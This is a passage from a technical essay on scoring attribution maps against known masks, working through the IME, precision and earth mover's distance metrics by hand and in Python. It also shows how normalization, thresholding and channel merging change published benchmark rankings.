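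Precision can also be low when IME is low. Suppose a map puts 97% of its importance on one pixel of the block and 1% on each of three pixels outside. IME is 0.03, but the top four pixels include three irrelevant ones, so precision is 0.25. Precision always uses as many top pixels as the mask contains, so an irrelevant pixel replaces each relevant one left out. It therefore can't penalize false alarms without also penalizing omissions, however little importance the false alarms carry.

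Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations show the first kind of disagreement on a larger scale. They select as many variables as are truly relevant, so their support score, F1, equals precision. The numbers below are averages for marginal importance when the target is a linear function of the variables. TabPFN-3 is a pretrained model for tabular data, and LightGBM and XGBoost build ensembles of decision trees.

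| Model | Precision | IME |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.60 |

LightGBM has slightly worse precision than TabPFN-3, but as measured by IME, it places half of its importance on irrelevant variables, while TabPFN-3 places almost none there. Part of this gap may come from refitting the tree models on one variable at a time with settings chosen for all variables together, which can cause overfitting and negative importance estimates. IME counts the absolute value of these estimates, whereas precision depends on the top of the ranking, which they rarely affect.

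IME is also more sensitive to outliers than precision is. If the four block pixels each have an importance of 1 and a single stray pixel has 6, IME is 6/10 = 0.6, but precision only drops to 0.75. Raising the stray value to 60 would increase IME to 0.94 and leave precision at 0.75. Arras and colleagues found the same pattern in their results. Mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy did, which they attribute to a few very high values outside the mask. Whether this is a weakness depends on the use. Someone looking at a heat map would notice the stray pixel first, so a score that is sensitive to it can be useful.

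### Empty maps and empty masks

If every importance value is 0, the formula divides 0 by 0 and IME is undefined. Grad-CAM sets negative values to 0, which sometimes leaves a map of all zeros, and Arras and colleagues discard the images where this happens. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also leave undefined cases out of their averages, but they report how many there were. Elastic net, a form of linear regression that can shrink coefficients to zero, gave all-zero conditional importance in 262 of 600 simulations in which the target depended only on products of variables. Its average IME in the other 338 was 0.52. Counting each of the 262 undefined cases as the worst score would raise the average to roughly 0.73.

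Leaving out empty maps makes a method that fails often look better than it is, and averages different methods over different inputs. Scoring empty maps as 0 would be worse, because a method that always returned all-zero maps would get the best possible score. An IME of 1 is a severe penalty for a map that places no importance on the wrong features, but it keeps all methods on the same inputs. Whichever rule a study uses, readers need to know how many maps it affected.

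The Python package xaitimesynth generates synthetic time series with known relevant stretches. The code in its *Metrics* returns the worst score, a mass accuracy of 0 (equivalent to an IME of 1), whenever a map's total is not positive. However, it adds up signed values. A map with −1 on each pixel of the relevant block and 0 elsewhere therefore gets the worst score, although its IME is 0. A map with 5 inside the mask and −4 outside gets 5/1 = 5, although the documentation gives the range as 0 to 1. Users can avoid both problems by passing in absolute values.

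If the mask is empty, meaning no feature is relevant, IME is 1 for every map that isn't entirely zero, however small its values. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen encounter this case when the target is a sum of products, because no variable is then useful alone and every true marginal importance is zero. They instead use marginal leakage, which is the total absolute importance divided by the variance of the target. Marginal leakage averages about 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 6.5 for XGBoost, whereas IME would be 1 for both.

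## Computing earth mover's distance

Unlike IME, EMD takes into account how far misplaced importance lies from the mask. The name comes from picturing the map as piles of earth and the mask as holes with the same total volume. EMD reflects the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the absolute values of the map and divide them by their sum. Pixel i then holds a mass p_i, and the total is 1.
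2. Divide a mass of 1 equally among the pixels of the mask. Each relevant pixel j should then receive q_j = 1/|F+|.
3. Set the price of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j to d_ij, the Euclidean distance between their centres.
4. Find the cheapest way to turn the map into the mask, and divide its cost by δmax.

The fourth step is a linear program, a minimization in which the cost and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the amounts γ_ij that move from pixel i to relevant pixel j:

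OT = minimum of (sum of γ_ij · d_ij over all i and j)

subject to:

sum of γ_ij over all j = p_i, for every pixel i

sum of γ_ij over all i = q_j, for every relevant pixel j

γ_ij ≥ 0

EMD = OT / δmax

The first constraint requires the mass moved from each pixel to equal the mass that pixel starts with, and the second requires the mass moved to each relevant pixel to equal that pixel's share. Mass that is already in the right place moves a distance of 0, so it adds nothing to the earth mover's distance.

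### Two maps worked by hand

Take the example grid and a map with all its mass on the pixel in row 1, column 1. Each of the four relevant pixels needs a quarter of the mass, so there is only one possible plan. One quarter stays, two quarters move by 1 and the last moves diagonally by √2:

OT = (0 + 1 + 1 + √2) / 4 ≈ 0.85

EMD = 0.85 / 9.90 ≈ 0.086

Most maps leave a choice of routes. The map that served earlier to compute an IME of 0.4 has absolute values that add up to 20, so each relevant pixel should hold 5 units. Subtracting this target from the actual values gives the surpluses and deficits:

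```
       1   2   3   4
  1    0  -2   1   1
  2   -3  -3   1   1
  3    1   1   0   0
  4    1   1   0   0
```

The four units on the right can move left along their rows, a total distance of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6. The two units at the bottom of column 1 can move straight up, which adds 3. Of the two units at the bottom of column 2, one has to fill the last gap in row 2, column 2, and the other has to go to row 2, column 1. If the upper unit moves straight up and the lower one moves diagonally, they add 1 + √5 ≈ 3.24. If they swap destinations, they add √2 + 2 ≈ 3.41. The shortest total distance is therefore 12.24, or 0.61 per unit of mass, and the EMD is 0.062.

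### Shifts and mixtures

Two properties of the transport cost make it possible to predict many results by hand. The first is that if a map is an exact copy of the mask shifted by some vector, OT equals the length of that vector. For example, an even map of the 2×2 block, moved three columns to the right, has an OT of 3 and an EMD of 0.30.

Moving every bit of mass back along the same vector obviously achieves this cost. To see that no plan can do better, write x_i and y_j for the positions of the pixels. The average length of all the moves is at least the length of the average move, which gives:

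sum of γ_ij · |x_i − y_j| ≥ |centre of mass of the map − centre of mass of the mask|

The right-hand side is the same for every plan, and for a rigid shift it equals the length of the shift. This holds even when the shifted copy overlaps the mask. If the block moves by one column, half of the mass could stay in the shared column while the other half moves two columns, and the average distance moved would still be 1.

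For maps of other shapes, the distance between the centres of mass is only a lower bound on the OT. An even ring around the mask has the same centre as the mask, so the bound is zero, but the OT is positive because the ring's mass still has to move. Shifting such a map by a vector changes its OT by at most the length of the vector, as long as no mass falls off the edge of the image.

The second property is that OT depends only on the difference between the two distributions, which is the surplus or deficit at each pixel, as in the grid above. Where the map and the mask both have mass on a pixel, the shared amount can stay there. Moving it away and replacing it with other mass never lowers OT, because a direct route is never longer than a detour.

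It follows that mixtures behave simply. Suppose a map consists of the true distribution with weight 1 − λ and some other map with weight λ. All the surpluses and deficits are then λ times those of the other map, so:

OT(mixture) = λ · OT(other map)

A map with all its mass in the lower right corner of the example grid has an OT of 9.21 and an EMD of 0.93, the worst possible score for this mask. If 90% of the mass covers the block evenly and 10% lies in that corner, the EMD is a tenth of this, or 0.093.

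### Converting EMD to pixels

Multiplying EMD by δmax gives the average distance in pixels that the mass has to travel. For a square image with n pixels on each side, δmax is (n − 1)·√2.

| Image | δmax in pixels | EMD for one pixel of average transport |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 9.90 | 0.101 |
| 64×64 | 89.1 | 0.0112 |
| 128×128 | 179.6 | 0.0056 |
| 224×224 | 315.4 | 0.0032 |

Gjølbye and colleagues report an average EMD of 0.101 for Integrated Gradients on brain scans with artificial lesions. Their images measure 128×128 pixels, so the importance was on average 18 pixels from where it should have been. The same EMD on a 64×64 image would mean 9 pixels. One reason to convert scores to pixels is that a score that looks close to perfect can correspond to an error that is large compared with the object.

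The average does not show how the error is distributed. By the two rules above, an EMD of 0.10 on a 64×64 image could come from a perfect copy of the mask shifted by 9 pixels, or from a map with 80% of its mass spread correctly and 20% in a copy of the mask 45 pixels away.

XAI-TRIS reverses the score so that 1 is best, so its scores have to be subtracted from 1 first. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form for a prototype web platform where researchers can submit an attribution method for automatic scoring. A score of 0.95 on that platform means an average error of about 4.5 pixels on a 64×64 image.

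### Solving the problem exactly

Clark and colleagues (in XAI-TRIS) and Gjølbye and colleagues both use the Python Optimal Transport library (POT). Its exact solver follows a 2011 implementation by Bonneel and co-workers and uses the network simplex algorithm. The algorithm starts from a plan that satisfies the constraints and searches for an unused route that would lower the transport cost. It shifts as much mass as possible onto that route, adjusts the other moves so the constraints still hold, and repeats this until no unused route would lower the cost.

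In Python, the calculation for a map `s` and a binary array `mask` of the same height `h` and width `w` is short:

```
xy = np.indices((h, w)).reshape(2, -1).T.astype(float)
p = np.abs(s).ravel() / np.abs(s).sum()
inside = mask.ravel() > 0
q = np.ones(inside.sum()) / inside.sum()
d = ot.dist(xy, xy[inside], metric='euclidean')
emd = ot.emd2(p, q, d) / np.hypot(h - 1, w - 1)
```

The `metric` argument is essential because `ot.dist` returns squared Euclidean distances by default, as POT's *User guide* explains. With squared distances, the block three columns off would have a distance of 9 instead of 3, and dividing by δmax would give 0.91 instead of 0.30. The mixture rule would also fail, because two short moves would add up to less than one long move over the same distance. A score above 1 is a sure sign of this mistake, but smaller errors can look plausible.

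The last line divides by the corner-to-corner distance, δmax, rather than by the largest entry of `d`. That entry is the largest distance from any pixel to a *relevant* pixel, so it depends on the mask and is often smaller.

#### Size and running time

The linear program has one unknown for each pairing of an image pixel with a relevant pixel. Two XAI-TRIS tetrominoes without their blurred edges cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so the program has about 2.1 million unknowns. Including the edges raises this to about 3.5 million. For a 224×224 image with 10% of its pixels in the mask, the number is about 250 million, and the distances alone take up 2 gigabytes.

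Almost all of the unknowns end up as zero. *Optimal Transport with Linear Programming*, a Python tutorial, notes that an optimal plan can be very sparse. It never needs more moves than the number of sending pixels plus the number of receiving pixels, minus one. With 2.1 million unknowns, this limit is 4,607. Network simplex exploits this sparsity, but large images still need a lot of memory and time. According to POT's guide, an image with n pixels needs memory on the order of n² and time on the order of n³·log n. Doubling an image's height and width multiplies n by 4, so memory grows 16-fold and the bound on the time grows more than 64-fold.

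Computing EMD for a single 64×64 map is manageable, but a benchmark has to score many maps. Clark and colleagues report about 24 hours of computation to score the maps for each XAI-TRIS scenario, with six processor threads per scenario. When Gjølbye and colleagues tuned attribution methods on EMD, each run tried 200 settings on up to 2,000 validation images, or up to 400,000 transport problems, and took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. At 400,000 problems, that is roughly one to three seconds of core time per map, including the time to make the map. For people with less computing power, Clark and colleagues recommend the 8×8 version of their data, where the linear program has at most 4,096 unknowns.

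According to POT's *Releases* (2025), versions of the library before 0.9.1 (August 2023) could return an incomplete transport plan for problems with more than about 46,000 points. A 224×224 image exceeds this limit, with 50,176 pixels. Version 0.9.1 also made `emd2` raise an error if the two total masses differ, so a missing rescaling step may have gone unnoticed in earlier versions.

### Shortcuts for large images

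The simplest way to save time is to shrink the map and the mask. Adding up the mass in each 2×2 group of pixels leaves a quarter as many pixels in each and a sixteenth as many unknowns. However, the EMD then no longer counts moves within a group. On the example grid, the whole relevant block would become one cell, so the EMD for the map with all its mass on a single pixel of the block would fall from 0.086 to 0.

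Grouping moves mass by at most 0.71 pixels, the distance from a pixel's centre to the centre of its group. It does this in both distributions, so OT can change by at most 1.41 pixels, or 0.016 in EMD on a 64×64 image. Whether this error is acceptable depends on how far apart the methods' scores are. In the brain scan results of Gjølbye and colleagues, the averages for Integrated Gradients, GradientShap (a gradient-based version of SHAP) and DeepLift (which compares neuron activations with those for a reference input) lie within 0.002 of one another, about a third of a pixel. Shrinking the maps could easily change the order of these methods.

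Distances should stay in original pixels. If an 8×8 grid is downsampled to 4×4 and the code measures distances in cells, δmax falls from 9.90 pixels to 4.24 cells, or 8.49 pixels. A block that is off by four of the original columns then gets an EMD of 0.47 instead of 0.40.

In some fields, it makes sense to shrink the maps much more. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) compared eight scores for models that predict where people look in a photograph. EMD was the only score that grew with spatial distance. It was also the slowest to compute, even though they first reduced the maps to 1/32 of their size. Each cell was then about as wide as one degree of visual angle (35 pixels), and they blur the eye-tracking data on that scale anyway. This reason for ignoring small distances doesn't apply to synthetic masks, which are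 exact to the pixel.

#### Sinkhorn approximation

The other common shortcut keeps the full image but changes the problem. It adds a term to the cost that rewards spreading mass over many routes:

minimum of (sum of γ_ij · d_ij + ε · sum of γ_ij · log γ_ij)

In the solution, each γ_ij then equals exp(−d_ij/ε) times one factor for the sending pixel and one for the receiving pixel. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until all the sums are right. Its running time grows roughly as n² instead of n³, and it runs well on graphics processors. Version 0.9.6 of POT, from September 2025, can also solve many Sinkhorn problems in parallel.

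However, the extra term makes some mass move unnecessarily. If the map on the example grid matches the block perfectly, then with ε = 1 only about half of the mass stays in place, and the rest moves to other pixels within the block. The transport cost is 0.55 pixels, which gives an EMD of 0.055 instead of 0. The map with all its mass on one pixel keeps its EMD of 0.086 because only one transport plan is possible. The approximation therefore reduces the difference between the two maps' EMDs by almost two thirds.

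With ε = 0.1, the error for the perfect map is negligible, but small values of ε slow the algorithm down and can cause numerical errors. POT provides special variants for small ε. It also provides the Sinkhorn divergence, which corrects for the bias by subtracting half the cost of transporting each distribution to itself. A perfect map then scores 0 again, though other maps can still differ from their exact scores. Network simplex solves the original problem exactly, and *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) counts it among the fastest methods for discrete problems. For images of 64×64 pixels, there seems to be little reason to approximate. Anyone who does should state ε and check a sample of maps against the exact solver.

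### What equal mass hides

Scaling the map to a total of 1 discards its overall strength. A map with values a thousand times smaller gets the same EMD, even if the method assigned almost no importance to any feature. An all-zero map can't be scaled, so its EMD is undefined, like its IME.

Scaling also changes how omissions count. If a map leaves out some relevant pixels, scaling puts more mass on the others, and the excess has to move to the gaps. This adds little to the EMD if the gaps are close by. Bylinskii and colleagues took true maps of where people looked and set a random 75% of the high-valued pixels to zero. EMD rose by only 17% of the difference between a perfect map and a uniform one. The corresponding figure was at least 50% for each of the six other scores.

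Omitting a whole region, such as the absent shape in the LIN mask of XAI-TRIS, raises EMD a lot. Suppose the T and the L are 40 pixels apart. If a map marks only the visible T, half of its mass has to move 40 pixels to the L, so its OT is about 20 pixels and its EMD about 0.22. A compact blob halfway between the shapes, covering neither, would score about the same, since all of its mass would travel 20 pixels. Bylinskii and colleagues observed a similar tendency in their data. When people look at several places, EMD can give a better score to a prediction that lies between them than to one that gets some of them right.

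#### Unbalanced and partial transport

Other versions of the problem don't require equal mass. The formula that Bylinskii and colleagues give moves an amount of mass equal to the smaller of the two totals, then adds a penalty equal to the difference between the totals times the largest distance in the image. Suppose the two pixels in the top row of the example block hold 0.25 each and the rest of the map is empty. All of the mass is in the right place but half is missing, so the penalty is 0.5 · 9.90 = 4.95 and the EMD is 0.5. Ordinary EMD would first double the values and then move half of the mass down by one pixel, for a score of 0.05.

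The penalty for unequal totals only makes sense if a total of 1 has some meaning for the map. Attribution methods return values in different units and on different scales, as gradients and Shapley values do, so comparing their totals would be arbitrary. Bylinskii and colleagues scale both maps to a sum of 1, which makes the penalty zero.

Partial transport moves only a fixed share of the mass, chosen to minimize the total mass times distance. With a share of 90%, the earlier map with 10% of its mass in the far corner would get a perfect score. This is useful if a few stray pixels should not count, but benchmarks are often meant to detect stray pixels.

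A version that relaxes only one side suits importance maps better. All of the map's mass still has to end up in the mask, but the relevant pixels no longer need equal shares. Each bit of importance then simply goes to the nearest relevant pixel:

one-sided cost = sum of p_i · (distance from pixel i to the nearest relevant pixel)

This needs no linear program. The map with all its mass on one pixel of the block would score 0, as would the map of the visible T, but the blob between the T and the L would still be penalized for its distance. Unlike EMD, the one-sided cost never penalizes omissions, so, like IME, it does not distinguish a complete map from one with a single bright pixel in the relevant region.

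Some versions fall between this extreme and ordinary EMD by penalizing unequal shares. POT has solvers for unbalanced and partial transport, and *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* extends the exact algorithm to unbalanced problems, including those that relax only one side. Each version except the one-sided extreme needs an extra setting, such as the size of the penalty or the share of mass to move, and scores computed with different settings are not comparable.

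### Features without a natural distance

EMD requires a meaningful distance between features. Pixels have one, and so do the points of a time series, where the distance is the time between them. OT is also much easier to compute when the points lie on a line, because it equals the spacing of the points times the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals of the map and the mask.

The columns of a table usually have no meaningful distance between them, because their order is arbitrary. Suppose a table lists age, income, blood pressure and other features, only age is relevant, and a map puts all its importance on income. If distance is measured by column position and age comes first, the earth mover's distance is 1 when income is the second column and 4 when it is the fifth, even though the data and the importance given to each feature are the same.

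One option is to set all distances between different columns to 1. OT then equals the share of mass on the wrong columns, with uneven distribution among the relevant columns also counted as error. This is a good score, but it doesn't reflect how far the mass has to move.

Another is to treat strongly correlated columns as close, for instance by setting the distance to 1 minus the absolute correlation. This would only lightly penalise importance placed on suppressor variables. In the earlier two-sensor example, x1 = s + d and x2 = d have a correlation of about 0.71 if signal and noise are equally strong. Placing all the importance on x2, which contains only noise, would then give an EMD of only 0.29. Clark and colleagues planned to extend EXACT from images to text and tables, but EMD could not carry over to tables unchanged.

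#### Electrodes on the scalp

EMD can also be used on spatial data other than images. In *Quantifying Spatial Domain Explanations in BCI using Earth Mover's Distance*, Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2024) applied it to electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The models had to identify from the recordings which fist, left or right, a person was moving or imagining moving. The researchers projected the 64 electrodes onto an 11×11 grid, marked the 21 that mattered most to each model, and used POT to compute the EMD between these and 21 electrodes near the motor areas of the brain.

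| Model | EMD as reported | Accuracy with all electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on covariances between electrodes | 7.16 | 73.6% |
| EEG Conformer (a transformer) | 8.93 | 68.6% |
| EEGNet (a convolutional network) | 9.29 | 67.0% |

The most accurate model is also the closest to the motor areas, which Rajpura and colleagues see as support for their findings. But they compared only three models, and the results cover only 14 of the 109 participants, selected because the covariance-based classifier did well on them. The 21 target electrodes come from what neuroscientists know about movement, not from the construction of the data, so a low EMD shows only that a model matches expectations, not that it matches a known truth.

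Rajpura and colleagues do not divide by the largest distance, which would be 14.1 cells on this grid. They also don't state the total mass, so their numbers are hard to convert to an average move. If the total mass was 1, the average move was more than 7 cells, which is hardly possible with a target in the middle of the grid, since even a corner is only 7.1 cells from the centre. If each marked electrode counted as 1, the total was 21 and the average move for the best model was about a third of a cell. The ranking of the three models is the same either way, because every map marks 21 electrodes.

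A flat grid also distorts the distances on a rounded head. The linear program requires only a distance between each pair of features, so distances along the scalp could replace those between grid cells.

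## Preparing the map: sign, rescaling and thresholds

EMD and IME require a single non-negative number per pixel, but attribution methods rarely return a map in that form. The values can be positive or negative, a colour image has three of them per pixel, and plotting code often rescales the map before displaying it. How a study converts the map can change which method scores best.

Multiplying every value in a map by the same constant, positive or negative, doesn't change either score, because both scores use absolute values and divide by the map's total. For example, scaling a map to a peak of 1 gives the same scores as scaling it to a total of 1. Almost every other operation changes the scores.

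### Negative values

One possible map of the example grid has 1 on each of the four block pixels, −1 on the pixel in row 8, column 8, and 0 everywhere else.

| Preparation | Inside the block / total | IME | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 4/5 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Positive values only | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed values | 4/3 | −0.33 | undefined |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 4/33.5 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

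Signed values give an IMA of 1.33, but IMA is a share and cannot exceed 1. EMD also cannot transport negative mass. The mistake of using signed values is easy to spot when the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, but the result often falls within it.

The last row uses min–max rescaling, which subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the range. This turns −1 into 0 and 0 into 0.5, and leaves 1 unchanged. The 59 pixels that had no importance now each have half as much as a pixel in the block, and the one pixel that was wrong has none. Min–max rescaling is convenient for drawing a heat map, so a signed map may already have gone through it before it is scored.

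The choice between absolute and positive values is less clear-cut. Dropping the negative values makes sense for a user who only wants to see the evidence for a class. But it makes the score unstable when a model uses suppressors. In the two-sensor example, the model computes x1 − x2, and Integrated Gradients returns x1 and −x2 as the importance values. The table shows two inputs with the same signal, the same prediction and equally strong noise.

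| Signal and noise | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 | IME, absolute values | IME, positive values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, d = 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| s = 1, d = −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

With positive values only, the score jumps from perfect to worst when the noise changes sign, although the model does the same thing in both cases. Taking absolute values counts the importance on the suppressor both times, so it is the better default for a benchmark meant to detect false attribution.

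### Why a faint haze dominates

The second example has no negative values, with 1 on each of the four block pixels and 0.1 on each of the other 60. The map would look nearly perfect as a heat map, but the faint pixels add up to 6 and the block pixels to only 4, so IME is 0.60. The misplaced mass has to travel about 4.9 pixels on average, which gives an EMD of 0.30.

| Preparation | Block pixels | Other pixels | IME | EMD | Precision |
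|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Values below 0.9 set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Precision is perfect in every row because the same four pixels always rank highest. Min–max rescaling ruined the first map but makes this one perfect, because the haze is now the lowest value and is rescaled to zero.

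The haze carries so much weight because irrelevant pixels usually far outnumber relevant ones. Suppose the mask has k of the image's N pixels, all equally bright, and every pixel outside has h times that brightness. Then:

IME = h·(N − k) / (k + h·(N − k))

IME reaches 0.5 when h = k/(N − k). On the example grid this is 4/60, or about 7% of the block's brightness. In a large image with a small object, a much fainter haze is enough. The average target in CLEVR-XAI covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so a haze at 2.7% of the target's brightness would hold half of the mass. In a heat map with 256 shades, that haze would be about seven shades from black, which few people would notice.

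Squaring the values of such a map would reduce its IME from 0.5 to 0.03, which is probably much of the reason a sum of squares gave the best mass accuracies in CLEVR-XAI. But squaring also magnifies bright errors. If each of the four block pixels has value 1 and a single pixel outside has value 2, squaring raises IME from 2/6 = 0.33 to 4/8 = 0.50. With higher powers, the brightest pixel dominates the map, and IME approaches 0 if that pixel is inside the block or 1 if it is outside.

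Whether removing the haze is legitimate depends on what the values mean. As Arras and colleagues note, the values of Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the reference image. If a map from this method looked like the example, the faint pixels would account for 60% of that difference, and a score that left them out would omit most of what the method attributes. Plain gradients have no such total, so removing the haze misrepresents them less, but it still discards evidence that the output responds slightly to changes all over the image.

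### Merging colour channels

Colour images need an extra step to combine each pixel's three importance values into one. Suppose a pixel outside the mask has values of 3, −2 and −1 in its three channels, a pixel inside has 1, 1 and 1, and the rest of the map is zero.

| Way of merging the channels | Outside pixel | Inside pixel | IME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then absolute value | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 | 0.67 |
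| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 3 | 0.82 |

A plain sum lets the channels cancel, so the outside pixel disappears. Summing can be reasonable for Integrated Gradients or SHAP, where the sum is the pixel's net contribution to the output. It makes less sense for gradients, because a model that responds strongly to a pixel's colour can have large gradients of opposite sign in different channels.

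Arras and colleagues found that taking the largest absolute value across channels gave the best rank accuracy for all the attribution methods, while sums of squares suited mass accuracy. The two scores they report for a method can therefore come from differently prepared maps, which may explain part of any gap between them. Arras and colleagues also tried squaring the gradients, and for some gradient methods this suited mass accuracy while unsquared gradients suited rank accuracy. If a study squares the gradients and then merges channels with a sum of squares, the score depends on the fourth powers of the gradients.

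Choosing the best rule for each method is a defensible way to find out what the method can achieve. Arras and colleagues point out that they departed from normal machine learning practice by using the same images for tuning and reporting. A user who has no mask can't choose a rule this way.

Summing absolute values across the three channels gives the same IME as scoring the channels separately with the mask repeated in each, so merging them adds no distortion.

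### Superpixels

LIME often works on superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, because a linear model with a few dozen features is easier to fit than one with thousands. Every pixel in a patch then receives the same importance.

Suppose one superpixel covers rows 1–3 and columns 1–3 of the example grid, and a map puts all its importance there. This is the best possible choice, because no other patch contains any of the block. Five of the nine pixels lie outside the mask, so IME is 5/9 = 0.56. EMD is 0.08, because the misplaced mass is right next to the block. IME therefore penalizes coarse maps much more than EMD does.

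Precision becomes arbitrary here because all nine pixels tie for first place. The top four could include anything from none to all of the relevant pixels, depending on how the code orders equal values. A study that computes precision for superpixel maps has to report how it breaks ties. Averaging precision over all possible orders gives 4/9 in this case.

### What "normalized" means in the published work

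Many papers say only that they normalized the maps. Clark and colleagues and Gjølbye and colleagues say in their definitions of EMD that the map and the mask are normalized to have the same mass, which clearly means dividing each by its total.

Gjølbye and colleagues are less clear about how they tuned their methods. They minimize the EMD between the mask and the absolute value of the *normalized* explanation, so some normalization comes before the absolute values. If this step divides by a constant, the order doesn't matter. If it is a min–max rescaling of signed values, the first map in this section would get an IME of 0.88 instead of 0.20. The sample configuration printed with the paper contains the line `normalize: true`, which does not settle which kind is used. The instructions in Clark and colleagues' XAI-TRIS code repository name the script that computes the scores, `eval.quantitative_metrics`,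 but do not describe how it prepares the maps. Anyone reproducing either set of numbers would need to check the order of operations in the scoring code.

Default settings can also hide thresholds. The Python library teex scores maps against masks with measures such as precision and recall. Its function for image maps divides pixels into highlighted and unhighlighted, using a default threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, all 64 pixels of the hazy map count as highlighted, but only 4 are relevant. At a threshold of 0.9, all highlighted pixels are relevant.

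### Thresholding in the brain lesion test

Gjølbye and colleagues provide the clearest published example of how much preparation can matter. Their paper introduces PatternLocal, a method that corrects LIME and similar explanations to reduce the importance of suppressors. Their lesion test uses brain scans from healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each slice. The lesions in a slice are either all compact or all irregular in shape, and a convolutional network has to classify the slice accordingly. The mask consists of the lesion pixels.

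PatternLocal and LIME worked on superpixels, while the other methods assigned a value to each pixel. Saliency is the size of the plain gradient, and Guided Backprop is a variant that discards negative signals during backpropagation. Sobel and Laplace are edge filters that do not use the model.

The table gives the average and standard deviation over the test images, first for whole maps and then for maps that keep only importance values above 0.9.

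| Method | EMD, whole map | IME, whole map | EMD, above 0.9 | IME, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 ± 0.034 | 0.969 ± 0.016 | 0.102 ± 0.065 | 0.827 ± 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.171 ± 0.025 | 0.971 ± 0.009 | 0.196 ± 0.062 | 0.976 ± 0.077 |
| Laplace | 0.131 ± 0.022 | 0.956 ± 0.011 | 0.185 ± 0.056 | 1.000 ± 0.008 |
| Sobel | 0.137 ± 0.022 | 0.950 ± 0.011 | 0.276 ± 0.051 | 1.000 ± 0.003 |
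| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 ± 0.021 | 0.894 ± 0.026 | 0.166 ± 0.038 | 0.538 ± 0.428 |
| Saliency | 0.124 ± 0.022 | 0.933 ± 0.018 | 0.171 ± 0.048 | 0.804 ± 0.331 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 ± 0.021 | 0.897 ± 0.026 | 0.171 ± 0.047 | 0.569 ± 0.422 |
| GradientShap | 0.102 ± 0.021 | 0.898 ± 0.025 | 0.158 ± 0.051 | 0.554 ± 0.422 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.124 ± 0.021 | 0.933 ± 0.018 | 0.167 ± 0.049 | 0.803 ± 0.336 |

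With whole maps, PatternLocal comes eighth out of nine on both scores. On average, its importance is about 30 pixels from where it should be, compared with 18 pixels for Integrated Gradients. With the threshold, PatternLocal comes first on EMD at about 18 pixels, and GradientShap is second at 28. On IME, PatternLocal rises only to sixth.

#### Why the two scores moved apart

The threshold improved the IME of Integrated Gradients from 0.894 to 0.538 but worsened its EMD from 0.101 to 0.166. A threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if the maps peak at about 1, so it keeps only pixels nearly as bright as the brightest one. A noisy gradient map may have very few of these.

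The large standard deviation, 0.428, is consistent with this. It is close to the 0.50 that an average of 0.538 would imply if every slice had an IME of exactly 0 or 1. For many slices, the few remaining pixels must therefore lie almost entirely inside or almost entirely outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues likewise conclude that the strongest values of the gradient-based methods are in the right place only about half the time. Even when they are, a pixel in one lesion leaves the others uncovered, and EMD increases because mass has to be moved across the brain to fill them.

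PatternLocal keeps an average of 2.5 superpixels per slice, and LIME keeps 4.5. Only 17% of PatternLocal's remaining mass lies in the lesions, so its IME is poor. Its good EMD indicates that much of the rest is nearby, as with the 3×3 patch on the example grid. Some of the excess is unavoidable, because superpixels can't exactly mark a lesion that crosses the border between two of them.

#### Is the thresholded comparison fairer?

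Gjølbye and colleagues argue that thresholding the map is more realistic. In unthresholded maps, they write, much of the importance is spread over moderately important superpixels that do not matter to a human reader but strongly affect both scores. They add that users of superpixel explanations often look only at the most important patches.

This is a reasonable description of how people use such maps. The haze arises because both PatternLocal and LIME were fitted in this test with a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. Such a penalty shrinks coefficients but hardly ever makes them exactly 0, so nearly every superpixel keeps some importance. A penalty on absolute values does produce zeros, so it would remove part of the haze from the maps that users see as well as from the scoring.

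The evidence for PatternLocal is still weaker than its first place suggests. The paper shows only one threshold for the lesion images. PatternLocal ranks eighth on EMD when all values are kept and first when only values above 0.9 are kept, but the results do not show where in between its rank changes, or whether it would stay first at 0.95. The threshold also leaves whole patches of the image for PatternLocal and LIME, but perhaps only a handful of pixels for the other methods. Part of PatternLocal's advantage on EMD may come simply from keeping a larger area.

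The threshold is also optional. Someone using Integrated Gradients on these images could keep the whole map and get an EMD of 0.101, practically the same as PatternLocal's best result of 0.102. If we take the better of each method's two EMD scores, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap, PatternLocal and DeepLift all fall within 0.002 of one another. Taking each method's better IME score puts PatternLocal sixth. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both XAI-TRIS and the lesion images, but the lesion results support this only for EMD after thresholding.

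Another weakness of a threshold relative to the peak is that one bright error can determine which pixels remain. Suppose each block pixel in the example grid has a value of 1 and a single outside pixel has 1.2. After scaling to a peak of 1, the block pixels have 0.83. A threshold of 0.9 then removes the entire block and keeps the error, so IME rises from 0.23 to 1. The table compares this map with the hazy one.

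| Threshold, as a share of the peak | IME, hazy map | IME, map with one bright error |
|---|---|---|
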